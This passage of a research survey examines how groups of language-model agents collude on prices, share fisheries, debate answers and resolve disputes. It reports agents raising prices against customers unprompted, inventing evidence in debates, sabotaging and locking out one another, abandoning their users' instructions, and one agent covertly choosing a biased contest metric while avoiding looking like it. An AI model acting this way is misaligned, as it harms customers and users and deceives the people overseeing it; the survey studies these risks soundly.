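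Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, measured prices against this competitive level. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for similar products over 300 periods and had no way to communicate except through their prices. Each saw the prices, its own sales and its own profits from the last 100 periods, as well as plans that it had written for itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but not that its competitor was a computer program. If both products cost 1 to make, seller 1 sells

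q₁ = 100e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units in each period, where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 1 at the end of the formula represents customers who buy from neither. From this we can work out what the sellers earn if they compete and if they act as a single monopoly:

| | Price | Profit per seller | Total units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 22 | 94 |
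| Monopoly | 1.92 | 34 | 73 |

Each seller is tempted to undercut the monopoly price. If one charges 1.92 and the other cuts its price to 1.66, the one that cuts earns 41 and the other 20. This is like the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, except that the sellers meet again in every period, so a seller may keep its price high for fear of retaliation.

Fish and colleagues ran the game 21 times with each of two prompts. The first repeated that the agent should aim for profit, and the second mentioned that lower prices usually lead to more sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but much higher with the first, where the sellers' combined profits came close to those of a monopoly. Neither prompt suggested cooperating with the competitor. In February 2026 the researchers confirmed the main result with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

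When one agent cut its price, the other, on average, cut its own too and raised it again only gradually. To test whether concern about price wars affected prices, the researchers returned to early points in the games and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

This shows that such a concern can raise prices, but not how much it contributed to the high prices in the original games. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, although agents may have expressed the same concern in other words. Some prices exceeded the monopoly level, so both sellers would have earned more by charging less. At least part of the overpricing was therefore a mistake rather than successful collusion.

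The two studies make a stronger case together because Anthropic's agents made explicit agreements when they could talk, while those of Fish and colleagues kept prices high without talking. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell colluded in another way, by dividing the market between them. But agents don't always cooperate against outsiders. In another of Anthropic's games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could communicate but all defected at the same time and earned less as a result.

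A shopkeeper who uses a pricing agent may not know that this is happening. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no. Banning prompts that call for collusion would not have prevented the high prices, because neither prompt called for it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also found collusion-like coordination that nobody had requested. They conclude that safeguards on individual agents aren't enough to prevent it and that designers should change the rules under which the agents interact.

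### Good agreements, and for whom

The bicycle example counts only the gains of the buyer and the seller, which is reasonable if the sale affects nobody else. For an agreement between sellers, the effect on customers must be counted too. In the market that Fish and colleagues simulated, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price would raise the two sellers' combined profit by about 23 in each period. By the standard measure for this kind of demand, their customers would lose about 39, with part of that loss falling on people who no longer buy. The agents would have done very well for the firms they represent, but the sellers and customers together would be worse off by about 16.

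It is also hard to tell from an agreement alone whether it is good for the person represented. The seller of the broken bicycle could have been satisfied with 38 dollars and never known that another model would have got 65. Anthropic could measure the difference because it ran the same market several times with different models. A trading platform could similarly replay a sample of past negotiations with other models and tell users how much they had lost or gained. This would reveal a weak agent but not collusion, because a colluding agent does well for its own user.

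Some remedies would also conflict with each other. Customers' agents need public prices to compare offers, but Anthropic's sellers used a public board to match their prices. Private messages let a buyer ask about details missing from a listing, and agents may need them to agree on rules for a shared resource or end a dispute. But sellers can also use them to fix minimum prices. A platform could show prices to customers and hide them from competing sellers, but then it would have to stop sellers' agents from posing as customers.

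## Can agents make and keep rules for a shared resource?

A rule for a shared resource protects the members of a group from one another, unlike an agreement between sellers, which can enrich the sellers at their customers' expense. Each member gains by taking more, but all lose if everyone does. In experiments, language-model agents that can talk often agree on sensible limits, and some groups keep to them for the whole game. It is less clear why they do. The reason matters because agents that follow a rule only because it is in their prompt may stop when the prompt changes.

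### A lake that regrows

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation of this problem. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each agent decides once a month how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. The group can therefore take at most 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 tons each, without reducing the next month's stock.

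| Monthly catch per agent | What happens to the lake | Total per agent over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | Refills to 100 every month | 120 tons |
| 12 tons | Falls to 80, then 40, and is empty in month 3 | 32 tons |
| 20 tons | Is empty in month 1 | 20 tons |

A single agent can still gain by overfishing. If one agent takes 20 tons in one month while the others take 10 each, the next month starts with 80 tons, and the group must cut its catch from 50 tons to 30 to let the lake refill. If all five share the cut equally, each gives up 4 tons. Over the two months, the agent that overfished is 6 tons ahead, each of the other four is 4 tons behind, and the group has lost 10 tons.

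### What talking adds

In GovSim, agents chose their catches privately. The software then revealed every catch, and the agents discussed what to do next. A group survived if the fish stock lasted 12 months. Each model was tested in 15 runs, split among the fishery, a pasture and a polluted river, all with the same arithmetic. GPT-4o groups survived eight times, Claude 3 Opus groups seven and GPT-4 Turbo groups six. Most of the other models, all from 2024 or earlier, never survived the full 12 months.

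In most conversations, the agents settled on a limit that the resource could sustain. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for the four best models, overuse rose by 22 per cent. Part of this rise may have occurred because agents no longer knew how much the others had caught, rather than because they couldn't talk. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a version of GovSim, reports that each agent's catch is announced during the discussion phase. Its own version drops the discussion but still shows agents the earlier catches, which would separate the two effects.

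Groups also survived four months longer on average when the researchers added a line to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. They based the line on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the line also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which they would otherwise have had to work out, so the improvement is weak evidence of moral reasoning.

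Later results fit the simpler explanation that weak models get the arithmetic wrong. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery with three runs per set-up. Large models sustained the fishery with or without the hint, while smaller ones failed without the hint. The researchers also mixed DeepSeek-V3 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini in one group, and report that the stronger model can lead the weaker one to behave more like it.

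A newcomer who hasn't agreed to a group's catch limit can undermine it. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish for three simulated months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The fish stock survived in five of 15 runs, compared with eight of 15 without the newcomer. That difference could easily be chance, but the average catch per agent also nearly halved. The other agents had no way to fine or expel the newcomer, though in one of the better runs it overfished at first and then cut its catch after they raised the matter.

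Anthropic saw a similar problem when it asked agents to manage job queues on a computing system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other means of coordinating. The agents soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have handled, so it's unclear how much work was lost.

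Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, and says the forum's success would depend on the agents' prompts, their motivations and the model's tendency to collaborate. GovSim somewhat supports this idea. But the agents would also have to follow the protocol, because an agent that kept asking for a slot 30 times a second while the others waited their turn would probably get most of the slots.

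### Paying to punish or reward

People often enforce such agreements at their own expense. To find out whether agents do, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pool instead of drawing on one. Seven agents each received 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. An agent that contributed c tokens, in a group of N members who contributed C in total, ended the round with

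20 − c + 1.6C/N

If all seven agents are in one group and contribute everything, each ends with 32 tokens. An agent that contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything ends with 47.

At the start of each round, agents chose between two groups. One had no sanctions. In the other, each member received 20 more tokens, which it could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the member punished. The agents could not send messages, and the software changed their names every round so that none could build a personal reputation.

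| Players | Average contribution | Choices to contribute 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

GPT-4o agents contributed steadily but almost never punished one another, so they can't have learned to contribute from being punished. The possibility of punishment may still have mattered, and so may the rewards. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suspect that agents which prefer rewards may not understand deterrence. That seems too harsh, because a reward in this game only moves a token from one agent to another, while each punishment destroys four tokens.

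The game also can't show how much the sanctions increased contributions, because the agents chose their own groups. Those already inclined to contribute may have been more likely to join the group with sanctions. To measure the effect of the sanctions, an experimenter would have to assign agents to the groups at random.

The researchers' main conclusion is that models trained to reason at length cooperate less. o1-mini's stated reasoning was that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. The prompt called the game a "public goods game", for which the textbook answer is to contribute nothing, so the model may partly have been repeating the textbook answer. However, o1-mini behaved much the same when the researchers retold the game as a story. All the reasoning models tested are now old, and two were run only once.

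### Norms passed between generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied whether cooperation can develop over time. Twelve agents started with 10 units each. In every round, software paired them at random and made one of each pair the donor. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met again, so a donor could gain from its generosity only if later partners rewarded it.

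After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. New agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined them for the next generation. Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations became much more cooperative in three of five runs. GPT-4o populations became less cooperative in all five, and in Gemini 1.5 Flash populations cooperation sometimes rose and then fell sharply. The three Claude populations that became more cooperative had donated 50 to 54 per cent of their resources in the first generation, while the other two had donated 44 and 47 per cent. Cooperation may have to start above some threshold in order to grow, but five runs are too few to establish this.

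Donors saw what the recipient had last given, what the partner who received it had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. This let a donor tell a stingy agent from one that had refused to help a stingy partner. When the researchers cut the record to one step, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and no longer grew among Gemini agents. The agents' strategies evidently depended on information about reputation.

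In another variant, donors could punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of theirs. With this option, Claude populations ended up richer on average and Gemini populations ended up poorer. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters, while Claude agents did so in only 0.06 per cent, or about four punishments across all five runs. If the option really helped Claude populations, it must have worked almost entirely as a threat, and the prompt included a warning that others might punish them.

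Selection may not explain the rise in cooperation either. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so generosity could have increased even if the survivors had been picked at random, as Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) tests for such a bias in a different game by adding a condition without selection.

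### Rules that agents write

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), agents in the GovSim fishery elect leaders, who can steer the discussion but can't force anyone to fish less. In Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents can propose laws as short Python programs, preview their effects and pass them by majority vote. Software then carries out the laws, so the experiment tests whether agents can make good rules, not whether they would keep them voluntarily.

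Each agent in this version needed seven units of fish per round and dropped out if it could not cover a shortfall from savings. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. When fish were plentiful, 21 of 40 groups without laws lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 30 of 40 groups with laws. The difference is suggestive but not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for six comparisons.

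Laws hardly helped when fish were scarce. In the harshest condition, the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough for only four agents. One group in 40 avoided starvation with laws, and none did without them. Agents often proposed expelling someone but rarely agreed to it. Across all conditions, 35 per cent of proposed catch limits passed, compared with 1.6 per cent of proposals whose preview named an agent for removal.

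Whether voting down these laws was a failure is debatable. Rehm counts a group as successful if nobody starves, even if it has expelled some of its members. Giving each group a reserve of 100 units raised the number of successes from one to 11, and ten of those 11 groups kept all five agents. Letting the models reason at length also produced 11 successes, but all of those groups expelled members. More reasoning therefore doesn't always make groups of agents worse at managing a common resource, though the public goods game might suggest that it does.

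The votes also depended heavily on presentation. Rehm put the same removal law to voters in different forms. They approved it on 8 per cent of ballots when the preview named who would be removed immediately, and on 55 per cent when the removal would come later and the preview named nobody. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had noticed it.

A single added sentence had an even larger effect. Under severe scarcity, agents approved their own removal 34 per cent of the time with no added sentence, 91 per cent of the time with one about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent with one about self-interest. They reported ethical concern on more than 90 per cent of ballots whichever sentence they saw, so we can predict little about their votes from their stated concern.

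*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules that a search program found by trial and error. One of its three games was a public goods game in which six agents could pay one token to take three from another. The agents voted on new rules every ten rounds, without debating them. The search program produced three rules: contribute all ten tokens, spend one token to punish anyone who gave less, and announce that you will contribute. The researchers then changed the multiplier on contributions. They scored each group on wealth and survival, with a deduction for punishment.

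| Multiplier | No rules | Agents' own rules | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The scores are comparable only within a row, because the standard for wealth changes with the multiplier. At 0.75, ten tokens in the pool become 7.5, so contributing loses money. The program had optimised its rules for a multiplier of 1.5, and agents with those rules kept contributing at 0.75. Agents that wrote their own rules could adapt them to the game they were in.

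Niranjani and colleagues emphasise that agents never proposed costly punishment in 30 runs of rule-making. However, only ten of those runs used the public goods game, the only game with an action for punishing. The agents did propose a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions, so they did not avoid sanctions altogether. The search program also had the advantage of testing its rules repeatedly against the score that the researchers used in the comparison.

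### A company's simulated towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a much looser experiment at the company Emergence AI. They ran five simulated towns, each with ten agents, for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The agents' prompts prohibited theft, violence and arson, among other things, and the agents could vote to change their town's constitution.

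Press coverage emphasised crime and disagreement in the mixed town. DigiconAsia reports that it had 352 crimes and that its agents rejected 37 per cent of proposals, while the town with only Claude agents had no crimes. The town with only Gemini agents had more crimes than the mixed town, with 683. Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime in the mixed town levelled off because of saturation or growing restraint, but the reason may also be that only three of the ten agents survived.

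The company says it ran each town several times with similar results, but it gives figures for only one run of each, and nobody else appears to have replicated the results. If they hold up, they show that the same written prohibitions can have very different effects on different models.

### Why does an agent keep a rule?

An agent may keep a rule because its group agreed on it, because breaking it would bring punishment, or because the prompt suggests keeping it. The first reason is closest to a norm as defined earlier. These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes only one condition.

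| Change | If agents accept the rule | If sanctions matter | If the prompt matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see or punish a breach | They keep it | They break it | They keep it |
| The operator imposes the rule instead of the group choosing it | They keep it less often | No change | No change |
| The prompt stops telling agents to follow the rules | They keep it | No change | They keep it less often |

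GovSim shows that formal sanctions aren't necessary, since some groups kept within sustainable limits without any. But the agents' catches were public, and even a selfish agent has some reason to preserve the fish. The evidence that the prompt matters is stronger, because the sentences Rehm added to it changed votes drastically while the law and the lake stayed the same. However, an agent that votes for a law may not obey it.

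Agents given the rules from the search program seem to obey the prompt against their own interests, but they may be contributing to avoid punishment. With a multiplier of 0.75 and six players, an agent that contributes ten tokens loses 8.75 after receiving its share of the pool. If it refused and the other five each spent one token to punish it, as their rules required, it would lose 15. Running the same game without the punishment rule would show whether the instruction to contribute is enough.

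None of these experiments isolates the effect of having agreed to a rule. Niranjani and colleagues varied who wrote the rules, but the rules also differed. A better test would let one group vote on a catch limit and give a second group the same limit, in the same words, as an order from the operator. The experimenters would have to tell each group truthfully, in its prompt, where its limit came from, and keep catches secret so that nobody could punish a breach. If both groups kept the limit equally well, the agreement would have made no difference.

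## When do agents disagree, and how do their disputes end?

Copies of one model often make the same choice in the same situation without a shared rule or any contact, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. When agents disagree, how the dispute ends depends largely on whether they are looking for an answer or carrying out instructions. In debates about questions with a right answer, they often give up correct answers. But in one experiment, agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged one another, and some groups had not settled their dispute by the end.

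### Agreement that nobody negotiated

In an early trial at Anthropic, 30 agents running on the same model started a shared programming project at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, each agent had to create something impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program.

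Copies aren't always this similar. Their first picks split almost evenly between the letters Q and M. But if a model puts most of its probability on one of many possible branch names, most copies will choose that name.

The branch names are good evidence of built-in similarity, because agents that started at the same moment could hardly have copied one another. The repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which all the agents defected at the same time, is less clear evidence because those agents could communicate and may have influenced each other. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

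Using several agents to check an answer helps less when the agents make similar mistakes. Suppose that each of five agents has a 70 per cent chance of being right on a question with two possible answers. The majority is right 84 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 70 per cent of the time if they always make the same mistakes. In that case, five matching answers are no more reliable than one. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that voting can lock in wrong answers when models' errors are highly correlated.

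Different models make more varied mistakes. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, asked pairs of models to find errors in another model's work. A judge who always picked the right answer when either model had it would have made 18 to 77 per cent fewer errors than the better model alone. Such pairs can therefore gain a lot from discussion if it leads them to the right answer.

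### Debating a question with a right answer

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had agents debate in the following way:

1. Each agent answers the question separately and explains its reasoning.
2. Software shows each agent the others' answers and asks it for an updated one.
3. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, by which time they nearly always agree.

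In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent counted 225 gems and the other, correctly, 595. After reading the other agent's solution, the first agent changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

The early results were encouraging. These are the percentages of correct answers from agents that ran on ChatGPT:

| | One agent | Vote among three | Debate among three |
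|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School maths problems | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |

The gain in arithmetic is large, but debate's four-point lead over voting on school maths could be due to chance. Du and colleagues also found cases where every agent started with a wrong answer but the group reached the right one. They noticed that the agents were rather agreeable. Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

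A vote among three is also an easy standard to beat, because a debate costs much more. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers one could buy for the price of a debate. With K agents and T rounds, including the first answers, the number is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the question and answer. If the question and answer are equally long, three agents that answer and then revise once cost as much as nine independent answers. Five agents cost as much as 20.

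Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied stricter comparisons to the results of nine published studies. In 123 cases, a group of agents had beaten a single answer from one agent, but in 53 of them the lead disappeared when the single agent could answer several times. In his own experiment, debate scored 1.5 percentage points lower than voting when both used the same amount of compute.

### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

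*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five agents with a simple vote on their first answers, using seven tests and several forms of debate. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, using the best form of debate for each model.

| Model | One agent | Vote | Best form of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.9 |

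Qwen's result depends almost entirely on one arithmetic test, where voting was right 99 per cent of the time and this form of debate 76 per cent. On the other six tests, both averaged about 73 per cent. For Llama, voting is still about two points ahead when the arithmetic test is excluded. The results are good evidence that debate adds little to a vote, but weaker evidence that it generally makes answers worse.

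To explain them, Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that it gives the right answer with probability 3/5. In each round, it adds one to an answer's count every time an agent gives that answer, itself included. If all five agents have the same belief, they give three right answers and two wrong ones on average. The counts rise to 6 and 4 on average, and the probability stays at 3/5. In general, if the counts add up to A, the belief in the right answer is p and the agent sees n answers, its expected new belief is

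(Ap + np)/(A + n) = p

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. It can go up or down, but its expected next value is always its present one.

The proof assumes that beliefs behave like these counts and that the agents whose answers an agent reads are, on average, as confident of the right answer as it is. It also assumes that agents give every answer the same weight, however good the argument for it. This last assumption is the most doubtful. Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the proof predicts, but it would also stay flat if agents did respond to arguments and good and bad ones happened to be equally persuasive.

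A debate can make the final vote worse even if it leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged. When agents get a sum wrong, they tend to give different answers, so the right answer easily wins a vote. After they have adopted one another's answers, they are more likely to share the same wrong one. This may be why the accuracy of Qwen's vote on arithmetic fell from 99 to 76 per cent after debate, below the roughly 81 per cent of a single agent.

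The result depends on the assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites both this proof and one by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats a vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that debate should help if agents state how confident they are and are more confident when they are right. Some models may also weigh arguments better than others. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate kept improving on the result of a vote with the small model Qwen3-4B, but helped little with the older Qwen2.5-3B.

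Choi and colleagues tried to make debates more accurate by having agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority. This raised Qwen's average accuracy in two-round debates from 73.3 to 76.3 per cent, still slightly below the 76.9 per cent achieved by a plain vote. Accuracy rose above 80 per cent when they instead prevented agents from changing correct answers, but this requires knowing the answers in advance.

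### Giving up correct answers

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports experiments in which groups of three agents debated their answers to test questions. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, the weaker Mistral-7B or a mixture of these. Across ten kinds of group and three tests, the group's majority was right less often after the debate than before in 21 of the 30 combinations. All ten groups got worse on common-sense questions, while six got better on school maths.

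Many of these changes are within the margin of error, but the largest are not. A group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 per cent on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark. Having a majority of stronger agents didn't always prevent losses, as two Llama agents with one Mistral agent lost 7 to 8 points on every test. Two GPT-4o-mini agents with one Mistral agent lost about two points at most, which could be chance.

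Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. This doesn't necessarily mean that bad arguments persuaded them more easily, since agents that are mostly right have more right answers to lose. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a condition for when this matters. Let a be the chance that an agent with a wrong answer corrects it in one round, and b the chance that an agent with a right answer abandons it. If a share p of the agents is right, one round changes that share by

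(1 − p)a − pb

which is negative when p is greater than a/(a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the limit is 75 per cent. A group that starts at 60 per cent rises to 66, but one that starts at 90 falls to 84, although its agents are three times as likely to correct a mistake as to make a new one.

The formula treats a and b as fixed, but Wynn and colleagues found that agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else in the group shared it. Giving way to two others who agree can be sensible, because two independent agents are often more reliable than one, but it is a mistake if the others are weaker or share the same error. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff for correct answers, and should maximise it, didn't significantly reduce how often they abandoned right answers.

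*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) measured this social influence with scripted peers. A model first answered 3,299 multiple-choice questions alone, then answered each one again after six peers had all given the same answer. In some versions, the prompt also included earlier rounds in which the peers had been consistently right or consistently wrong, but the model was not told which. The table gives the percentage of questions that a model got right alone but wrong in the group.

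| Model | Peers wrong, no history | Peers wrong after being right | Peers right after being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.2 | 15.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 95.3 | 79.4 | 27.5 |

Weng and colleagues call all of these conformity, but the last column seems to show the opposite, because the model rejects its peers' right answer even though it would have chosen that answer alone. Llama 3.1 70B was hard to mislead directly but very easy to steer away from a right answer. Qwen2 7B followed almost anyone. Larger models usually answered more independently, though all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

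The goal that the prompt sets for a debate also affects its outcome. When Chen and colleagues asked a strong agent and a weak one to reach a consensus, the strong agent gave up correct judgements, and the pair performed near the average of the two. When they assigned the agents opposite sides and asked each to convince a judge, the agents made overconfident claims and invented evidence, and the results were worse than those of one strong agent. Results were best when they asked both agents to add missing evidence and admit the other's correct points, while software checked that their quotations were exact. On average, this beat the stronger agent alone, and it also beat repeated answers at the same cost.

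Groups can also develop habits that a test of one agent would miss. In *GILCID*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for groupthink, a group's tendency to protect its agreement at the expense of judgement. They report that groups of agents moved towards more extreme positions, some agents fell silent and others came under pressure to conform. The strength of these effects depended on the task, the size of the group and whether it had an authority figure. Huang and colleagues also found that agents conformed and deferred to authority without being told to.

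### When each agent knows something different

In most of these debates, the agents had the same question and the same facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that discussion can't add information about the answer in that case, although it may help by giving the models more time to work. Discussion should be much more useful when each agent knows something that the others don't.

Social psychologists study this situation with hidden profiles, tasks in which the facts that everyone knows point to the wrong choice. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, describe one in which four agents choose a place of safety. All four know that West City and East Town have supplies or shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one thing that the others don't:

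- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A large fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together suggest that water will cover the bridge, and the last two suggest that nobody can get through the tunnel. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is therefore the right choice. But no agent can work this out alone, and none knows that the others have different facts.

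Li and colleagues gave three such tasks to groups of people and groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

Across 15 models and 65 tasks, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. People made the same kind of mistake, though discussion brought them closer to what they could achieve with all the facts.

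The main problem is that agents don't disclose what they know. On a set of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups normally chose correctly 3.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers added each agent's facts to its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6 per cent, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. In a less intrusive remedy, each agent shared one or two facts and said why the leading option might be wrong, for two rounds, before anyone decided. This raised accuracy to 80 per cent.

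Anthropic ran similar tests on groups of four agents, which chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. Each model played 400 episodes. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, reached the right majority decision about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for the other models. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the shared facts must have misled those groups. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time.

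### Why more scepticism doesn't solve the problem

Agents fail at hidden profiles when they give too little weight to information from a single agent, but sometimes that agent is lying. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so an honest report would eventually contradict a false one, but nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

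Suppose an agent sides with a lone dissenter against the apparent consensus with probability w, and can't tell whether the dissenter is honest or lying. It is then right with probability w if the dissenter is honest and 1 − w if the dissenter is lying. Lowering w from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the agent's accuracy with lying dissenters from 20 to 80 per cent, but lowers its accuracy with honest ones from 80 to 20 per cent. If the two cases are equally common, the agent is right half the time whatever w is. It can become more accurate in both cases only by learning to tell honest dissenters from lying ones.

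When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to dissent, the group's accuracy on hidden-profile tasks rose from 23 to 49 per cent. The same instruction reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 89 to 31 per cent, apparently because its groups were already sharing information well. Mythos 5 did well in both of Anthropic's tests, which suggests that a model can become better at judging sources without simply becoming more or less trusting.

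An agent is more likely to distinguish the two cases if it can check a report against others or see how reliable its source has been. Anthropic points out that people rely on institutions for this. Courts discount the testimony of interested parties but protect a lone witness, and a reputation gives people something to lose by lying. Most agents in these experiments met as strangers and had no reputation to protect.

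### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can get in each other's way even when they have the same goal. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Sonnet 4.6 agents submitted 876 changes in the largest group, and Opus 4.6 agents submitted 980, but few made it into the shared code. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted.

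In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model instructions that could not all be satisfied. All three had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared machine, but one was told to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model it tested.

All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They undid one another's work, locked each other out and disguised their own software to protect it. Being copies didn't help, because each made the same assumption and retaliated in much the same way.

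Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- Force: one agent shut the others out.
- Passivity: all but one gave up.
- Truce: all three agreed on a way to stop.
- No settlement: the conflict was still open when time ran out.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, typically after the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. In many of these episodes, the agents apologised in notes left with the code, removed their harmful software and asked for a person to step in.

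The 98 per cent figure describes how the disputes ended but leaves out much of what happened before. Agents running on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the others out and restored their access later. A more capable agent can do more damage before it changes course, and on a real system some of that damage might be permanent. Anthropic doesn't report a version in which the agents knew about each other from the start, so we can't tell how much of the fighting came from the misunderstanding and how much from the instructions.

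### A contest that the agents devised

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest. They agreed to measure how well the program performed in each language and keep it in whichever language performed best. Rust won in the episode that Anthropic describes, and the Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

Unlike fighting, the contest gave the agents a result they could all check, and it left one working program where continued sabotage might have left none. But the Rust agent had proposed it expecting to win, and described the idea in its reasoning as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would appear neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The choice of measure probably decided the winner before the contest began, whereas the coin toss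 in the earlier restaurant example gave both diners an equal chance.

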